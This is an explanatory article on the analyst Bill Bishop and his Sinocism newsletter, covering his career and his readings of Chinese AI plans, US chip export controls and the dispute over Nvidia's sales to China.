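# Bill Bishop's Sinocism commentary on Chinese AI policy and US–China technology rivalry

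## Who Bill Bishop is and what he writes about

Bill Bishop is an American analyst of Chinese politics and the author of Sinocism, a subscription newsletter that he writes in Washington and sends out four times a week. He reads the speeches, plans and newspaper commentaries that the Chinese Communist Party publishes, selects the ones he thinks matter, and comments on them. He also makes a weekly podcast, Sharp China, with the broadcaster Andrew Sharp. Sinocism covers all of public life in the People's Republic of China (the PRC, as Bishop usually calls the country and its government). Bishop writes about artificial intelligence mostly as part of two larger subjects, the Party's plans for the economy and the contest with the United States over advanced technology.

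### From MarketWatch to a blocked blog

Bishop knew China long before he wrote about it for a living. *Bill Bishop*, a profile by the Lowy Institute, the Australian think tank where he is a nonresident fellow, lists three stays in Beijing: the spring of 1989, the autumn of 1991 to the summer of 1993, and 2005 to 2015. He was first there as an exchange student at Peking University. He had about three weeks of classes before his teachers joined the Tiananmen protests, he told media writer Brian Morrissey in The Rebooting Show's *Sinocism's Bill Bishop on building a solo publishing business* (2023). CBS News hired him to help cover the protests, according to a 2017 profile by Substack, the newsletter platform he later joined. In the early 1990s he translated Chinese literature and then assisted the Baltimore Sun's bureau chief.

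After earning a master's degree in China studies at Johns Hopkins, Bishop worked for a stock-data company in California. In 1997 he helped found MarketWatch, a free financial news site. He ran its advertising and consumer website but was never one of its journalists. He left as Dow Jones was buying the company at the end of 2004.

Bishop moved to Beijing in 2005 to build his next venture, an online games company that ChinaFile identifies as Red Mushroom Studios. Bishop says it ran out of money in the second quarter of 2008, while Substack gives the year as 2009. He told Morrissey that it failed because "we just didn't execute," not because of the financial crash or Chinese regulation. He was at home with small children and needed something to do, so he began to blog.

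Bishop recalled in 2023 that the blog became Sinocism in late 2011 or January 2012, while his own older biography says 2011. It was running by the spring of 2012, when the Party put Bo Xilai, one of its most senior politicians, under investigation and Bo's wife was suspected of murdering a British businessman. A friend with millions of followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, linked to one of Bishop's posts on the affair. Traffic hit a record for about twelve hours before Chinese censors blocked the site permanently. To get around the block, Bishop turned on an option to email each post to readers, and this became the newsletter. Xi Jinping became Party leader that November, so Sinocism has covered almost all of his rule.

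Sinocism was free for its first five years. Bishop asked for donations and raised $100,000 in one year, but, as he told Substack, he "got sick of begging." He wrote a column on China for the New York Times's DealBook section in 2012 and 2013 and moved to Washington in 2015. Substack's founders, looking for a first customer, offered to build their product around his needs. According to Substack (2021), he had 30,000 free readers when he introduced paid subscriptions on 15 October 2017, and he took in more than $100,000 that day. That would be roughly 850 subscribers at the opening price of $118 a year. Four months later he bought a small stake in Substack.

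In November 2017 Bishop (2017) told readers that the free weekly edition of Sinocism would move to Axios, a news site known for very short items, while the daily edition would stay behind its paywall at a higher price. Axios (2017) published the first issue of the weekly, Axios China, on 10 November. By June 2018 Bishop had announced that it had passed 50,000 subscribers (Axios, 2018). The last edition listed on his Axios author page, *Bill Bishop of Sinocism*, is dated 10 May 2019. His contract let him take the combined mailing list with him, which by then had about 60,000 addresses.

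### The newsletter and the podcast

*Get smarter about China*, Bishop's subscription page, advertises analysis, commentary, selected links in Chinese and English, and "occasional original reporting" for $20 a month or $218 a year. A typical issue opens with a summary of the day's main items; Bishop (2024) called this summary the "Essential Eight". The items follow, usually with a comment from Bishop and then passages from news reports or official Chinese texts, often in his translation. In the early years he left most of the Chinese untranslated because he thought serious readers could manage without help. Charging for subscriptions gave him a reason to reach readers who needed translations.

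The issues from early November 2026 give a fair idea of what Bishop covers. He published from Monday to Thursday in the first week and, after taking a day off, on three days of the second. His subjects included a Central Committee meeting, a stock market rescue, falling marriage numbers, the central bank's quarterly report and remarks on AI by the premier, Li Qiang. Six of the seven titles mentioned the American chip company Nvidia or its chief executive, because the company's dealings with China had become a scandal in Washington.

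Bishop prefers to be called an "analyst, commentator and meta-editor", Turvill (2021) reported in *The original Substacker*. He rarely writes long essays, and told Morrissey that China was "too big and too complicated" for him to write a useful one three times a week. His positions therefore build up over months in short remarks attached to other people's texts, and readers who want his full argument on chips or on DeepSeek have to assemble it from those remarks.

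Sharp China partly makes up for this. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, announced the programme in the autumn of 2022 as a joint project of the two publications. He had earlier persuaded Bishop to charge for Sinocism, and said he found it essential but had always hoped for more of Bishop's own opinions. Sharp, a former sports journalist, interviews Bishop, for an hour or more in recent episodes. Most episodes are for subscribers, but Bishop makes some free. The show notes, which list topics and sometimes related articles, are generally free to read.

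### Readers and influence

Bishop's sales page claims that "nearly 400,000" investors, policymakers, executives, diplomats, journalists and scholars read his newsletters. His earlier figures, also self-reported, were more than 90,000 in July 2021 and 142,000 in February 2023. *WTF2.0* (Bishop, 2025) put the number at nearly 360,000. The latest figure almost certainly counts everyone on the mailing list, most of whom pay nothing. He told Turvill that a "single-digit percentage" subscribed. He told Morrissey that growth was coming from Substack's recommendations of newsletters to people signing up for other ones, and that many of the newcomers had simply clicked a box that was already filled in. He called them "less qualified", and the share who paid was falling. If one in twenty of 400,000 people paid, he would have 20,000 paying readers, but the real figure may well be lower; the Lowy Institute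 says only "thousands". A measure that doesn't depend on his word is Substack's chart of paid news publications, where the newsletter directory Reletter showed Sinocism in sixth place in November 2026.

Sinocism is well regarded among people who write about China. Evan Osnos, who reported from Beijing for the New Yorker, called it "the presidential daily brief for China hands", after the intelligence summary that American presidents receive. Josh Ye wrote in the South China Morning Post that Bishop was leading Western readers' move to specialist newsletters. When Bishop left Beijing in 2015, ChinaFile placed him "among the most plugged-in people" in the city. In July 2021, a magazine run by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, told Chinese journalists that Western elites treated Sinocism as a must-read. Censors had blocked it nine years earlier. Bishop reprints the Osnos and Xinhua lines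 on his sales page, along with praise from Thompson, a friend and business partner, so these endorsements were selected by someone with an interest in promoting the newsletter.

The evidence that Bishop influences government is weaker. Washingtonian (2021) put him in the foreign affairs section of its list of people outside government who shape policy, alongside former officials such as Michèle Flournoy. The list is the editors' judgement and reflects reputation. Bishop and Substack, in which he holds shares, say that diplomats and policymakers make up much of the readership. That is quite believable for a Washington newsletter on this subject, but none of this evidence links a particular decision to anything he wrote.

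Bishop says subscriptions are the newsletter's only source of revenue. He told Morrissey that some critics call him a Sinophobe, while another renamed his newsletter "Sino-Communism".

### What the paywall hides

Non-paying readers see each issue's title and either a list of its contents or its opening lines. The preview of the 10 November 2026 issue cuts off mid-sentence as Bishop begins his advice to Nvidia's board. The preview two days later listed "Nvidia fallout" as the third item without indicating his view of it. Non-paying readers cannot see the comments further down, the annotated links or the subscribers' discussions, though Bishop has offered newcomers two weeks' access to the full archive (*The Sinocism China Newsletter now has a 14 day free trial*).

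This limits what an outsider can fairly claim about him. The free lines tend to cover the day's lead story, so only subscribers see a remark on chips in the fifth item of an issue about the stock market. He may also qualify a firm opening three paragraphs later. If the free text doesn't mention a subject, that doesn't show he has ignored it. Nobody can score his forecasts from the free material alone, since both the correct and incorrect ones may be behind the paywall. His free podcast episodes, interviews, open posts and translations are better evidence because they present his public comments at length. They show what he thinks when he explains himself, but much less about how often he has changed his mind.

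### Who makes policy in Beijing

Much of what Bishop reads comes from a system in which the government carries out the Party's decisions. Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary, with the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and the wider Politburo of about two dozen. The Central Committee, which has some 200 full members, nominally ranks above them. It meets about once a year in a session called a plenum and approves the main documents. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns the Party's line into plans, regulations and budgets, and ministries and provinces then work out the details.

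In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The State Council drafted the full plan from them, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved it the following March. AI policy follows the same sequence. The Politburo may hold a study session, at which an expert lectures the leaders and Xi gives instructions; state media then publish an official summary, or readout. The State Council follows with detailed measures, as it did in August 2025 with AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, society and government. Readers can judge how much weight a text carries by its place in this sequence, which is why Bishop pays such attention to who issued it. His issue of 2 November 2026 drew on three documents from a single plenum: the resolution, Xi's explanation of it, and the official account of how it was drafted.

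### The October 2022 controls and three companies

The central document on the American side is a set of export rules that the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China any chip that met two thresholds: a data exchange speed with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and a computing power score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performed 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992.

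The rules also required American firms to get a licence before supplying equipment to Chinese factories that produced advanced processors or memory, and American citizens to get one before helping such factories. They applied to certain goods that foreign companies made with American technology, so a manufacturer in Taiwan could not simply replace American suppliers. The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips for weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of its citizens. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said more broadly that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Beijing calls the controls an attempt to hold back China's development.

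Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the processors used to train most of the world's leading AI models, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chips. Customers also stay with Nvidia because years of AI code have been written for its CUDA programming system. Within weeks of the US export rules, Nvidia offered Chinese buyers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Washington extended the rules to cover the A800 a year later.

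Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms group, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It also relied on TSMC until American rules cut it off in 2020, leaving it with Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, because only the Dutch company ASML sells them and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. SMIC gets similar results from older machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. The equipment controls therefore limit how many Ascend chips SMIC can make to replace the Nvidia chips that the chip controls keep out of China.

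## How he reads Beijing's AI plans and rules

When Xi Jinping gives an instruction in an authoritative text, Bishop expects ministries and companies to follow it eventually, whatever their own preferences. He said this most plainly in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* (28 August 2025), where he disagreed with people who thought Chinese firms would keep buying American chips because they preferred them. He agreed that many firms wanted the best technology, but wrote that "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences" and that too many people were dismissing "the signal Xi sent" at a Politburo study session on AI that April.

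His evidence was how the Party had treated technology companies a few years earlier. He pointed out that Jack Ma, the founder of the internet group Alibaba, had not wanted to go into "the regulatory meat grinder", and that private tutoring companies had not wanted the government to destroy their business. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, between 2020 and 2022 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ma's finance company, Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and gutted a tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

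These cases are good evidence that the Party can stop companies from doing something profitable, for example by ordering a tutoring firm to close within weeks. They are weaker evidence about a policy that requires companies to make something they cannot yet make, because an order alone will not reduce the number of defective chips a factory produces.

### The April 2025 study session

Bishop's issue of Sinocism on the Politburo's AI study session of 25 April 2025 is a good example of his method. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the session. Bishop translated the full readout from the evening news on CCTV, the state broadcaster, and printed the Chinese under each English paragraph. He put the passages he thought important above the translation, with a sentence or two of comment on each. He also checked who appeared in the footage of the meeting.

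Printing the Chinese matters because Party documents use set phrases that English translations often blur. In the official translation of the communiqué from the Central Committee's meeting that October, China was striving "to take a leading position" in science and technology. Bishop corrected this in Sinocism's *Fourth Plenum communiqué; New CMC vice chair; US-China meetings; Nexperia mess*, writing that the Chinese "really is seize the commanding heights".

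Readers can check Bishop's own translation of the April text against one by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the two are close. Bishop has Xi calling on China to "gain the advantage" in AI, while CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) has "win superiority", which sounds more aggressive; the Chinese word allows either. Bishop also includes a sentence, missing from CSET's version, in which Xi admits that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. That admission helps to explain the instruction on chips in the next paragraph.

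In that paragraph Xi told officials to concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "independent, controllable" system of AI hardware and software. The phrase means technology that China owns and no foreign government can cut off. Because the goal includes software, it applies to Nvidia's CUDA programming system as much as to its processors. Bishop called the passage more bad news for Nvidia and more good news for Huawei.

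The second passage he picked out was about using AI. Xi listed China's advantages (plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many settings for applying AI, and a vast market) and called for companies to lead joint work with universities and research institutes. Bishop took this to mean that Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy and society "much faster".

His third choice was the last paragraph of the readout, in which Xi described AI as a potential "international public good", promised to help the countries of the Global South develop their own capabilities, and called for common rules and standards. Bishop thought this read "like a smart response" to the AI Diffusion rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers and rationed advanced AI chips among them. Washington was indeed limiting how much computing power most countries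 could have while Beijing was offering help, but the readout does not mention the rule, and Beijing had been making similar proposals for years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* traces Beijing's global governance initiatives back to 2022. Washington soon moved to rescind the rule, but Beijing kept making the offer. The paragraph therefore looks more like part of a standing programme that happened to suit the moment than like a reply, a possibility Bishop did not rule out when he wrote "reads like".

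Bishop's highlights left out AI's risks and regulation, although the session's official topic was the development and regulation of AI. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. CSET put this in its opening summary. Bishop's full translation included it too, but subscribers who read only the highlights would have thought the meeting was about chips, growth and rivalry with the United States.

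He also did not compare the text with the readout of the Politburo's only earlier session on AI, in October 2018, though he often makes or invites such comparisons. In *Central Economic Work Conference concludes; Five Musts and Eight Key Tasks; US-Japan-China* (2025), for example, he linked to the previous year's readout so readers could see what had changed. The comparison matters for the April session because Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* described Xi's priorities as "not-so-new". If the instruction was old, its repetition shows that Xi still meant it, and perhaps also that repeating it for seven years had not been enough.

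CCTV by convention shows the Politburo members who attend a meeting, so an absence from the footage is significant. When Bishop checked the April footage, General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, did not appear. Bishop took this as "another sign that he is in trouble". His inference, though unrelated to AI, proved correct in October, when the Central Committee gave He's post to another general.

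### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

Any comparison of Beijing's AI plans over time has to start with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) presents it as an "aspirational document" with broad goals up to 2030, by which time China meant to lead the world in AI. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the science ministry then coordinated the work, regulators mostly did not intervene, and provinces and cities competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent. Much of the state's money came from existing government venture funds, which the plan directed towards AI.

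This history supports half of Bishop's premise. Officials and investors responded quickly to the 2017 plan from China's leadership, so it was a good guide to where money would go. But it was a poor guide to what China would get for that money. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was clear that the Chinese companies had fallen behind in the kind of AI that now mattered most.

By early 2025 Sinocism was translating the Party's own explanations of its AI policy. One was Gao's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, on the meaning of Xi's statements about AI. According to a note above the translation, Gao's laboratory was a Huawei partner and was on the US entity list, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Readers could see from the note that Gao, who was explaining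 why China needs its own technology, worked with a company that sells it.

AI Plus is the most detailed plan of these years. Li Qiang announced the idea in March 2024, and the State Council published its full instructions on 26 August 2025. The AI reference site Meta-Guide lists targets for three stages. By 2027, more than 70 percent of the relevant users are to have adopted smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). By 2030, the figure is to pass 90 percent and AI is to be a major source of growth. By 2035, China is to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

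Bishop called the document "ambitious" and translated it in full. The next day he came back to one section, on the foundations that AI needs, and chose three of its items:

- On models, the State Council asked for research into several different technical approaches, cheaper ways of training and running models, and better methods of evaluating them.
- On computing power, it promised support for AI chips and for the software that makes them usable, for very large computing clusters, and for a national network to match supply with demand. The network would draw on "Eastern Data, Western Computing", an existing scheme that places data centres in the country's west to serve the cities of the east.
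- On open source, it encouraged universities to count contributions to publicly shared software towards students' credits and teachers' appraisals, and it asked for projects with international influence.

He thought the section fitted a Financial Times report that China's capacity to make advanced chips was about to rise sharply. He wondered whether chips "far behind" Nvidia's would be good enough for policymakers to squeeze Nvidia out, but did not answer the question. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) also highlights open source, but gives equal attention to data and talent, which were not among Bishop's three.

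AI Plus is the best support for reading Xi's words in the April readout as a forecast. Xi spoke of chips and basic software, and four months later the State Council's plan included an item on chips and the software for them. The plan also set percentages and dates for the wider use of AI he had called for, and its item on open source corresponded to the readout's "international public good." But Li had launched AI Plus a year before the study session, so officials may well have been drafting parts of the plan when Xi spoke, and his speech may have summed up a policy that the ministries were helping to write.

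The language stayed in use. In December 2025 the annual economic conference resolved to "deepen and expand" AI Plus and improve AI governance. On 29 April 2026 the vice premier Ding Xuexiang said that only independent innovation would let China's AI withstand "any containment or suppression", according to Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026). In May Li visited a robotics centre and a Xiaomi car factory in Beijing. Sinocism translated Zou's account, in *Li Qiang Stresses During Beijing Inspection*, without comment. The account repeats six characters from the title of the April 2025 readout, 突出应用导向. Sinocism translated them as "maintain an application-oriented approach" the first time and "highlight an application orientation" the second, so the repetition is obvious only in the Chinese.

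Bishop gives no view about AI in the free titles and opening lines of his issues on the latest documents, the Fifth Plenum papers and Li's remarks on AI in November 2026. In February, Li had called for a comprehensive push in AI innovation, industry and application at a State Council study session on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

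### Rules on algorithms and generative AI

China's internet regulator and chief online censor, the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote the country's main AI rules, which Singer and Sheehan go through in order. The March 2022 rules made platforms disclose more about the algorithms that recommend news, videos and goods, and give users some control over them. Platforms added a switch for turning recommendations off, but nobody could enforce a clause requiring them to "actively transmit positive energy". The January 2023 rules required labels on AI-generated content and real names from people using deepfake services.

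The rules on generative AI, by contrast, changed because companies objected to them. The regulator's draft of April 2023 required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of everything a model learned from or produced, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held round tables and published suggested changes, and companies, above all Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was noticeably softer. The change shows that how reliably an official text indicates policy depends heavily on the document's rank. It doesn't refute Bishop, whose premise concerns Xi's own instructions rather than an agency's drafts.

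On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held another study session, on cleaning up the internet. In *Hong Kong fire; Politburo study session on strengthening Internet governance; Japan-China* (2025), Bishop argued that the leadership had once treated AI as a new industry in need of regulation but was now treating it as an "instrument of social control". He pointed to Xi's description of AI as a "support condition" for governing, and to the instructions to use it to understand public opinion and anticipate trouble. He inferred that the regulator and the security services had a mandate to speed up AI-driven censorship and surveillance. He also expected a crackdown on the agencies that manage online influencers, and on platform algorithms that favour engagement over political correctness.

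Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) repeated his reading the next day. CSET separately reached much the same view in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), according to which Xi regards AI as "more of an enabler for than a threat to" Party control of the internet. Agreement between two translators is decent evidence about the text's tone. Bishop went further and inferred a mandate for the security services, but he hedged this with "suggests" and "implies", and only later orders or purchases could confirm it.

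His reading also does not fully fit Singer and Sheehan's theory of Chinese AI policy. They argue that Beijing loosens the rules to help companies grow when it feels technologically weak, and tightens them when it feels strong. After the success of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, Beijing felt strong but the economy was weak, so they thought its next moves were unusually hard to predict. In their account, growth and control compete. If Bishop is right about November, the two have partly stopped competing, because a Party that uses AI to police opinion gains from the spread of AI as well as from restraining it.

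The same issue quoted an article by Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's municipal propaganda department, who wanted developers to train large models on approved texts so that the models would reflect socialist values throughout. Bishop took this as a reason for American companies and regulators to be "even more cautious" about Chinese open-source models. The warning is reasonable, but Zhao's article was a recommendation, and a city propaganda official does not decide what companies elsewhere use as training data. The article counts for much less than a speech by Xi under Bishop's own principle of weighing a text by its source.

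### Global proposals and talks with Washington

Li Qiang soon followed up Xi's paragraph on the "international public good" by announcing plans in July 2025 for a Chinese-led body to promote cooperation on AI (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). Bishop quoted the paragraph again in October, this time tying it to the free Chinese models that developing countries were adopting.

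In *Xi to speak at WAIC* (2026), published in July, Bishop called Xi's keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai an "upgrade", because the most senior speaker in earlier years had been Li. He told readers to expect to hear a lot about China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its plans for helping the rest of the world. Xi did speak about building a "just and equitable" system of global governance, and Chinese officials used the conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. This was a safe forecast, since Bishop was drawing on a Xinhua commentary that had already covered the same themes.

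Sinocism posted a translation of Xi's speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026). The speech opens with questions, including how people will get along with machines that "begin to think" and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. The translation carries no comment, so it is not evidence of what Bishop thinks of China's proposals. It is credited as "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com", which means an American AI model now does the first draft for a newsletter that built its paid business partly on Bishop's translations.

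Bishop's public commentary on safety talks between the two governments is even more limited. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. Two years later, at their summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. The Chinese announcement gave no details, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors".

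In his issue on the summit, *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability; Taiwan; Putin to Beijing* (2026), Bishop applied his usual method to both governments. He compared their official accounts and noted which points Beijing had left out, including shared positions on Iran and North Korea. He considered the agreed formula, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a big win for Xi. The free part of the issue does not discuss the AI dialogue, and "Li and Ding on AI" appears only in the title.

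### Slogans, agencies and company interests

One objection to this close reading is that officials in China can easily repeat the leader's words without acting on them. Lingua Sinica reported that provincial leaders scrambled to show that they agreed with Xi after the April 2025 session. An official who quotes a phrase about self-reliance may be about to spend money on it, or may only be protecting himself. Companies face a similar choice. DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference describes the officials' careful language as guidance "that companies will interpret" and might profit from following. When a phrase spreads through hundreds of speeches, Bishop's readers can tell that people heard it, but they need other evidence that anyone has acted on it.

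Bishop supplies some of the contrary evidence himself. His issue of 1 December 2025 relayed a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest models on Nvidia chips in data centres across south-east Asia, seven months after Xi had asked for an independent system. A year later Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. None of this strictly contradicts Xi's text, in which he told the country to build its own chips but did not forbid anyone to use foreign ones in the meantime. An instruction from the top can be sincere and still leave companies free to do as they like for several years.

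Beijing also deliberately keeps its options open. In late 2025 officials told data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, exempting only a few private companies. Trivium China pointed out in *Doing their own work well* that the guidance was not a published regulation, so the government could let some foreign chips back in if the domestic ones fell short. Like Bishop, Trivium nonetheless saw every sign that China was "all in" on self-sufficiency.

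That guidance is stronger evidence for his reading than speeches are, because companies had to change what they bought. Bishop had also set a similar test in August 2025, writing that if Washington approved a modified version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip and Chinese firms bought it in bulk, "my take is wrong". The adoption targets in AI Plus are harder to check, because local officials who have to report 70 percent by 2027 will have good reason to define AI use loosely.

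## His argument about chip controls and Nvidia

Bishop thinks Washington cannot keep China dependent on American AI chips by selling them, because Xi Jinping has already decided that China will make its own. He also criticized the export controls in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (17 September 2025), where he called them a "patchwork" with "glaring loopholes" and wrote that the officials who wanted to close the loopholes had lost their influence or their jobs.

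### The chips Washington allowed

Nvidia got round the October 2022 rules with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower data transfer. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, and the American equipment rules covered factories working at 16 nanometres or below. In October 2023 Washington removed data transfer speed from its criteria, which ended A800 sales to China, and added lower limits on computing power for chips with a lot of it relative to their area. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The rules score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 performs 296 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400.

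In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20 to China, as Bishop had predicted in January, but it reversed the decision in July. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), Bishop said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump directly and that the reversal had bypassed the usual national security review. The government later asked for 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

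The topics listed for Sharp China's *Nvidia Can Sell H20 Chips to China Again* include "a win-win deal for Nvidia and the PRC" and whether Beijing could use its hold over rare earths to get more concessions. But within weeks, according to reports discussed in Sharp China's *Two Weeks of Nvidia Angst; Stocks and Real Estate*, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia and warned Chinese companies against buying the H20.

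### Why he expects sales to fail

Bishop's explanation for the refusal has three steps:

1. Xi has ordered China to build its own AI stack, above all the chips and the software that runs on them.
2. The Party and the security services outrank the companies that would rather buy from Nvidia.
3. Chinese companies will therefore stop buying American chips when the leadership judges that Chinese ones will do, however many they have bought already.

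He bases the first two steps on the April 2025 study session and the earlier crackdown on Alibaba and the tutoring companies. The third step is his answer to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States was withholding its three best grades of chip but wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found this insulting. Bishop thought Lutnick had only strengthened groups that already wanted to do without Nvidia: the security services, the bureaucracy, and companies such as Huawei and SMIC that would get the orders.

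Bishop called Lutnick's plan "just another variant of the 'China Fantasy'". The phrase comes from the title of a 2007 book by the American journalist James Mann, who attacked the claim, then common among American politicians and executives, that trade would gradually make China democratic. In both cases, Americans keep selling to China and expect the sales to change its course, regardless of the Party's stated intentions.

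The comparison is a little unfair to Lutnick. He was predicting that customers would get stuck with a supplier, which is common in technology and doesn't require Chinese politics to change. Microsoft's Windows still runs most desktop computers in China after years of official campaigns to replace it. Bishop wrote in September that there was a "long history of the failure of that argument" for technologies Beijing considers strategic, but he named no cases. AI chips may well be different from office computers, since Xi has singled them out personally and an American president can cut off the supply.

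Bishop also doesn't say when Chinese companies would leave Nvidia. Even if they are certain to leave eventually, they might buy its chips for another ten years, and Lutnick could reasonably call that a success.

### The case for selling

Huang's argument is broader than Lutnick's. In a CNBC interview that Sinocism quoted at length, he said that the platform with the most developers wins, as the iPhone and Windows did, and that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. He argued that AI everywhere will run best on American chips if those researchers write their programs for them, but that forcing them to write for Huawei's chips would give Huawei a platform it can sell in other countries.

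Bishop replied that an American global standard is "anathema to Xi Jinping". That is a good reason to doubt that Xi will allow one, but it doesn't address the second half of Huang's case, that the United States will be worse off if half the world's researchers learn to work without Nvidia. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reported Huang's complaint that his company's share had fallen to zero, and his warning that what harms China can harm America more. Nvidia's later results don't support that warning in purely commercial terms. Its quarterly revenue was up 103 percent in November 2026, though some of its overseas customers were renting computing power to Chinese companies.

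Ben Thompson, Bishop's podcast partner, opposes the chip ban for another reason, and the two debated it in February 2025. Thompson mainly worries about Taiwan. He argues that Beijing has something to lose by attacking or blockading the island while Chinese companies rely on chips from TSMC, including those it makes for Nvidia, and that the ban reduces that loss. He would rather restrict the machines China needs to make its own chips. When Trump later approved a stronger Nvidia chip for China, Thompson's newsletter Stratechery called it "A Good Decision".

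Thompson's argument requires China to stay dependent only while Taiwan is in danger, so Bishop's point about Xi's long-term aim weakens it less than Lutnick's. It still weakens Thompson's argument somewhat, because Beijing can refuse to buy the chips, leaving Washington with nothing to offer. It is also doubtful that access to AI chips would much affect a decision about Taiwan, which the Party treats as a matter of sovereignty.

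A third group of critics accepts Bishop's facts but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller agrees that Beijing is steering companies away from Nvidia, citing the $47 billion state chip fund it launched in May 2024. He argues that the controls push those companies towards Chinese suppliers and so strengthen the rival that Washington fears.

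He and Bishop disagree about how fast China would have moved without the controls. The history of Beijing's chip funds favours Bishop, since the 2024 fund was the third and the first was set up in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. But private companies such as Alibaba had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could still buy Nvidia's best, and the controls gave them one. Both points are probably true. If so, lifting the controls now would not undo the change, because Beijing has its own reasons to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips.

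### The test he set himself

In August 2025, Bishop said the test was whether Chinese companies would buy a modified Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H200, in bulk once Washington approved it. If they did, Beijing's rejection of the H20 had been a "ploy" to get something better. If officials kept discouraging purchases of the much stronger chip, he found it hard to see how Nvidia's sales in China could recover.

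Early evidence fit his argument. On the day he wrote, Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter and assumed none for the next. It said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips if "geopolitical issues" were resolved. Huang estimated the whole opportunity in China that year at $50 billion. Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for China.

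In the September issue, Bishop still allowed that Beijing might be bargaining. It might be rejecting only the "hobbled" chips, and might want the modified Blackwell, or even the full one, along with looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. He wrote that a trade deal would probably include large Chinese purchases, and that the promise of a huge chip order could help win Trump over. He called it a "binary situation" for Nvidia, in which either Beijing was bargaining and the market would reopen, or the market was closed for good.

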